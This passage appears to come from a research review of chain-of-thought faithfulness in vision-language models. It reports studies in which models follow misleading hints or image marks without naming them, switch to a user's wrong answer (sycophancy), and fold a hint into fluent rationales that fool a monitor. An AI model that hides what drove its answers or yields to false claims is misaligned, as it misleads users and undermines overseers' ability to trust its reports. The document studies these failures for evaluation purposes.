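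The models reported relying on the background in 41% to 94% of the relevant Waterbirds rationales. On CelebA, no model reported using gender in more than 1% of rationales, though many mentioned the person's gender. This fits the suggestion that models report only cues that sound like good reasons, since water behind a bird is reasonable evidence about the bird, while a person's gender is poor evidence about their hair.

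The advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared on Waterbirds. LLaVA-CoT had the highest reporting rate, at 94%, and VLM-R1's was 83%, compared with 88% for QVQ, 87% for o4-mini, and 81% and 70% for the two Gemini models. So the large difference on the depth questions may be specific to hints and marks, rather than reflect how often the two groups report their reasons in general. But neither of these datasets has paired versions of the same photograph, so the test can't show whether the background or the person's gender changed any particular answer.

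### Naming a cue and resisting it

A model can report a misleading cue and still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) measured reporting and following separately. Its simplest task shows several coloured polygons and asks, for example, what colour the eight-sided one is. A text hint, marks on the image, or both can point to a wrong option. A response *follows* the cue if it picks that option and *names* the cue if the rationale mentions the hint or the marks, even to reject them. A silent failure is a response that follows a cue without naming any.

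One experiment used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without cues. It compared the model's responses to the same scenes with misleading marks alone and with misleading marks plus a misleading hint.

| Response | Marks only | Marks and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Follows, names a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Follows, names no cue | 40 | 6 |
| Resists, names a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resists, names no cue | 3 | 1 |

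Adding the hint raised the error rate from 88% to 98%, while silent failures fell from 80% to 12%. Anyone who tracked only silent failures would have concluded that the model had improved. The reason is that the rate of silent failures is a product:

$$P(\text{silent failure}) = P(\text{follows}) \times \big(1 - P(\text{names a cue} \mid \text{follows})\big)$$

With marks alone this is $0.88 \times 0.91 = 0.80$, and with both cues it is $0.98 \times 0.12 = 0.12$. The product fell because the drop in the second factor outweighed the rise in the first.

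The model also mentioned the marks almost as rarely as before. Of the 49 rationales that followed both cues, 35 named only the hint, three named only the marks, five named both and six named neither. The marks went unmentioned in 41 of 49 errors, or 84%, compared with 91% when they were the only cue. Nearly all the increase in disclosure came from naming the hint, which a score that gives credit for naming either cue would miss. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't test whether the model could identify the marks when asked, so it may not have recognised them as an endorsement.

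Results were mixed for the other models and for a second task, which used photographs with recoloured objects. The table shows how many scenes each model followed the cue on and how many silent failures it had, first with marks alone and then with both cues.

| Task | Model | Scenes | Followed | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
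| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| Photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| Photographs | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Errors rose in every row, but silent failures fell in only three, all on polygons. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-9B on polygons with both cues. It named a cue in all 48 responses but followed the cues in 24 and resisted them in 24, so naming a cue did not predict whether it would follow them.

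Rahimiakbar and colleagues present their main result as a counterexample to the idea that models that fail silently less often are better at resisting cues, not as a general law. They chose to focus on the Qwen2.5 polygon comparison after running the experiments. The 10-point rise in its error rate has a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 18 points, but the interval includes zero after a correction for all 24 comparisons across models, tasks and measures. The fall in silent failures was much larger, and its interval is far from zero. The hint also makes the combined cue stronger and easier to put into words, so the experiment can't show that naming a cue causes a model to follow it.

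### Asking for disclosure

Asking a model to state its visual evidence and mention any cues reduced silent failures in only four of 12 combinations of model and task. Errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two. On 40 of the polygon scenes, the instruction cut Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures from six to zero, but the model still followed the cues on 39. On 65 photographs, its error rate rose from 83% to 95%, and it named cues less often.

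Attributing the text hint to an earlier annotator who might be wrong had a similar effect. Silent failures fell from 39 to 5 out of 49, while errors stayed at 43. Evidently, Qwen2.5-VL could write that a suggestion came from a fallible person and still adopt it.

### Commercial models and longer rationales

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on commercial models, which their records list as gpt-6-luna, claude-haiku-5-5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite. In four of the results, all with misleading cues in both text and image, the difference between naming a cue and resisting it is especially clear. The second task uses two-option questions about art style and visual similarity.

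| Task | Model | Followed the cues | Named a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | claude-haiku-5-5 | 2 of 49 | 40 of 49 |
| Photographs | gpt-6-luna | 0 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Style and similarity | claude-haiku-5-5 | 19 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Style and similarity | gpt-6-luna | 19 of 22 | 0 of 22 |

On each task, the two models resisted the misleading cues about equally well, although one usually named a cue and the other rarely or never did. The samples are small and the test procedures differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

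A cue can also disappear into a rationale that appears to be about the image. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, used mathematics problems in which the image contains the entire question. The only text that bore on the answer was a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a bribed official's tip. They sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without, and measured its effect as

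$$\text{TE} = P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{no hint})$$

If a model picks B in one of ten responses without the hint and in six of ten with it, the hint's effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The subtraction matters because one of the six B answers would probably have occurred without the hint, so its rationale would have no influence from the hint to report.

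They then gave the rationales to a monitor, another model that judges whether the hint influenced the answer. When they told the monitor there might be a hint, it did better on Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, than on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, because the reasoning models mentioned hints more often. When they asked only whether the answer had come mainly from the text or from the image, the order reversed. The reasoning models had worked the hint into long, fluent derivations that seemed to be based on the diagram, while the instruction-tuned models' shorter rationales visibly contradicted the image. The second test is closer to ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

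In these tests, writing the hint on the image instead of in the prompt usually changed little about its effect or how easily the monitor detected it. Balasubramanian and colleagues had found that models reported written hints in images less often than hints in text. The two studies used different models and measures, but these tests suggest that image cues go unreported partly because they are subtle, not only because they are in the image.

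### When the description changes to fit the cue

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) had a user assert a wrong answer to questions about clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly without pressure. Averaged over five ways of phrasing the assertion in a single prompt, Gemini 3 Flash switched to the user's answer least often (17%) and Mistral Small 4 most often (60%). Simply stating the wrong answer generally changed more answers than appealing to authority or expressing confidence.

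Judge models compared each rationale with the one the model had written without pressure and decided whether the reasoning had changed to fit the user's claim. Their decisions nearly always matched whether the answer had changed to fit it too. But a rationale can change in this way without reporting the user's influence, by describing the image differently. On clock questions, the first sign of the change was usually a different reading of the clock, so a reader would see a description and a matching answer, with nothing to show that the user had supplied the time. Islam and colleagues treat this analysis of where the change began as exploratory because annotators agreed less well on it.

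Islam and colleagues also retested three models on questions where the model had yielded to all five kinds of pressure. They gave each model back its own original rationale, left the user's assertion in place, and let it answer again. On the mathematics problems, 79.2% of the wrong answers changed back to the correct one, compared with 31.4% on pathology slides. They conclude that on the mathematics problems the answer follows from the reasoning.

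A control by Rahimiakbar and colleagues makes that conclusion less certain. On 50 photographs with misleading cues, Qwen2.5-VL answered 30 correctly when given back the rationale it had written without the cue, and 38 when given only the answer from that earlier response. When they kept the rationale but removed whatever identified the answer, it got just one right. A restored rationale normally reveals the answer, so a model may simply copy it. But the edited rationales had also lost most of their useful detail, so the control doesn't show that reasoning is irrelevant. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) raises a similar doubt about medical VQA, where a model that follows inserted reasoning may be using its content or just deferring to text that looks authoritative.

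### What an unmentioned cue proves

A rationale that leaves out a cue is incomplete, but it may still describe part of what produced the answer. A cue can lead the model to write a sentence that then determines the answer, as the chandeliers did in the earlier example.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found evidence of this in text-only models, where hints that the rationale never mentioned could still affect the answer through the rationale. In some models, more than half of the rationales flagged by the cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. A larger budget for generating rationales raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint, up to 90% in some settings. The cue test is therefore good at showing that a rationale omitted a particular influence, which matters a great deal if the influence is a user's mistake or a person's gender. By itself, it can't show that the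 rest of the rationale is unfaithful, and passing it shows little about influences that nobody planted.

### Reporting more cues while becoming less consistent

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning report cues more often than other models do. Zhao and colleagues found that consistency generally fell during such training. The first result concerns whether a rationale names the cue, and the second concerns whether its conclusion matches the answer. A rationale can have either property without the other, so the results can seem to conflict if both are read as measuring "faithfulness", as the papers' wording suggests. In each row below, the hint and the model's answer are both "no".

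| Rationale | Names the cue | Conclusion matches the answer |
|---|---|---|
| He is wearing a tie, but the hint says no, so I'll go with no. | Yes | Yes |
| The hint says no, but he is wearing a tie, so he is dressed formally. | Yes | No |
| His jacket is casual, so he is not dressed formally. | No | Yes |
| He is wearing a tie, so he is dressed formally. | No | No |

If training turned rationales like the third into rationales like the second, the model would mention more cues but become less consistent. The judges' definitions also differ. The first rationale would pass the consistency check used by Zhao and colleagues, which covers only the final conclusion, but Balasubramanian and colleagues' judge would flag its sudden change of direction. The second rationale mentions the hint, which is enough for Rahimiakbar and colleagues, but Balasubramanian and colleagues would class the hint as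 discarded.

The two results also come from different kinds of comparison. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared finished models that differ in size, training data and developer, and three of their four models trained with reinforcement learning are closed. Zhao and colleagues followed one open model through individual training runs, and also found closed models much more consistent than open ones. The closed models may well both report more cues and contradict themselves less for reasons that have little to do with the answer-only reward.

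Chua and Evans suggest why the reward might matter. Developers often train ordinary chat models with a reward model that scores the whole response, and it may score a rationale lower if it says the model followed a professor's opinion. When they used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it preferred responses that hid the cue. A reward based only on the answer doesn't penalise mentioning the cue, and mentioning it may help the model weigh it. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models that developers used. If they are right, a judge that rewards well-written descriptions of an image could also teach a VQA model to leave out a hint.

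For a decisive comparison, researchers would train copies of one starting model on the same images and questions, some by imitating rationales and others with an answer-only reward. They could train a third group with an added judge that scores the rationale. Each kind of training would need several runs, because Zhao and colleagues found large differences between random seeds. The researchers would test every copy at regular intervals on the same paired questions, using text and image cues that never appeared in training. They would record whether each response followed the cue, whether it named that cue, and whether the rationale's conclusion matched the answer.

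The researchers would have to report these results for all the questions, not only for those on which the cue changed the answer. Suppose a cue changes 40 answers before training and the rationale mentions it in 10 of them, a reporting rate of 25%. If training then stops the cue from changing the answer in 28 of the 30 unreported cases and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%, even though no rationale has become more open about the cue. They should also ask each copy directly whether it can see the marks on the image, since a model can't report a cue it doesn't recognise.
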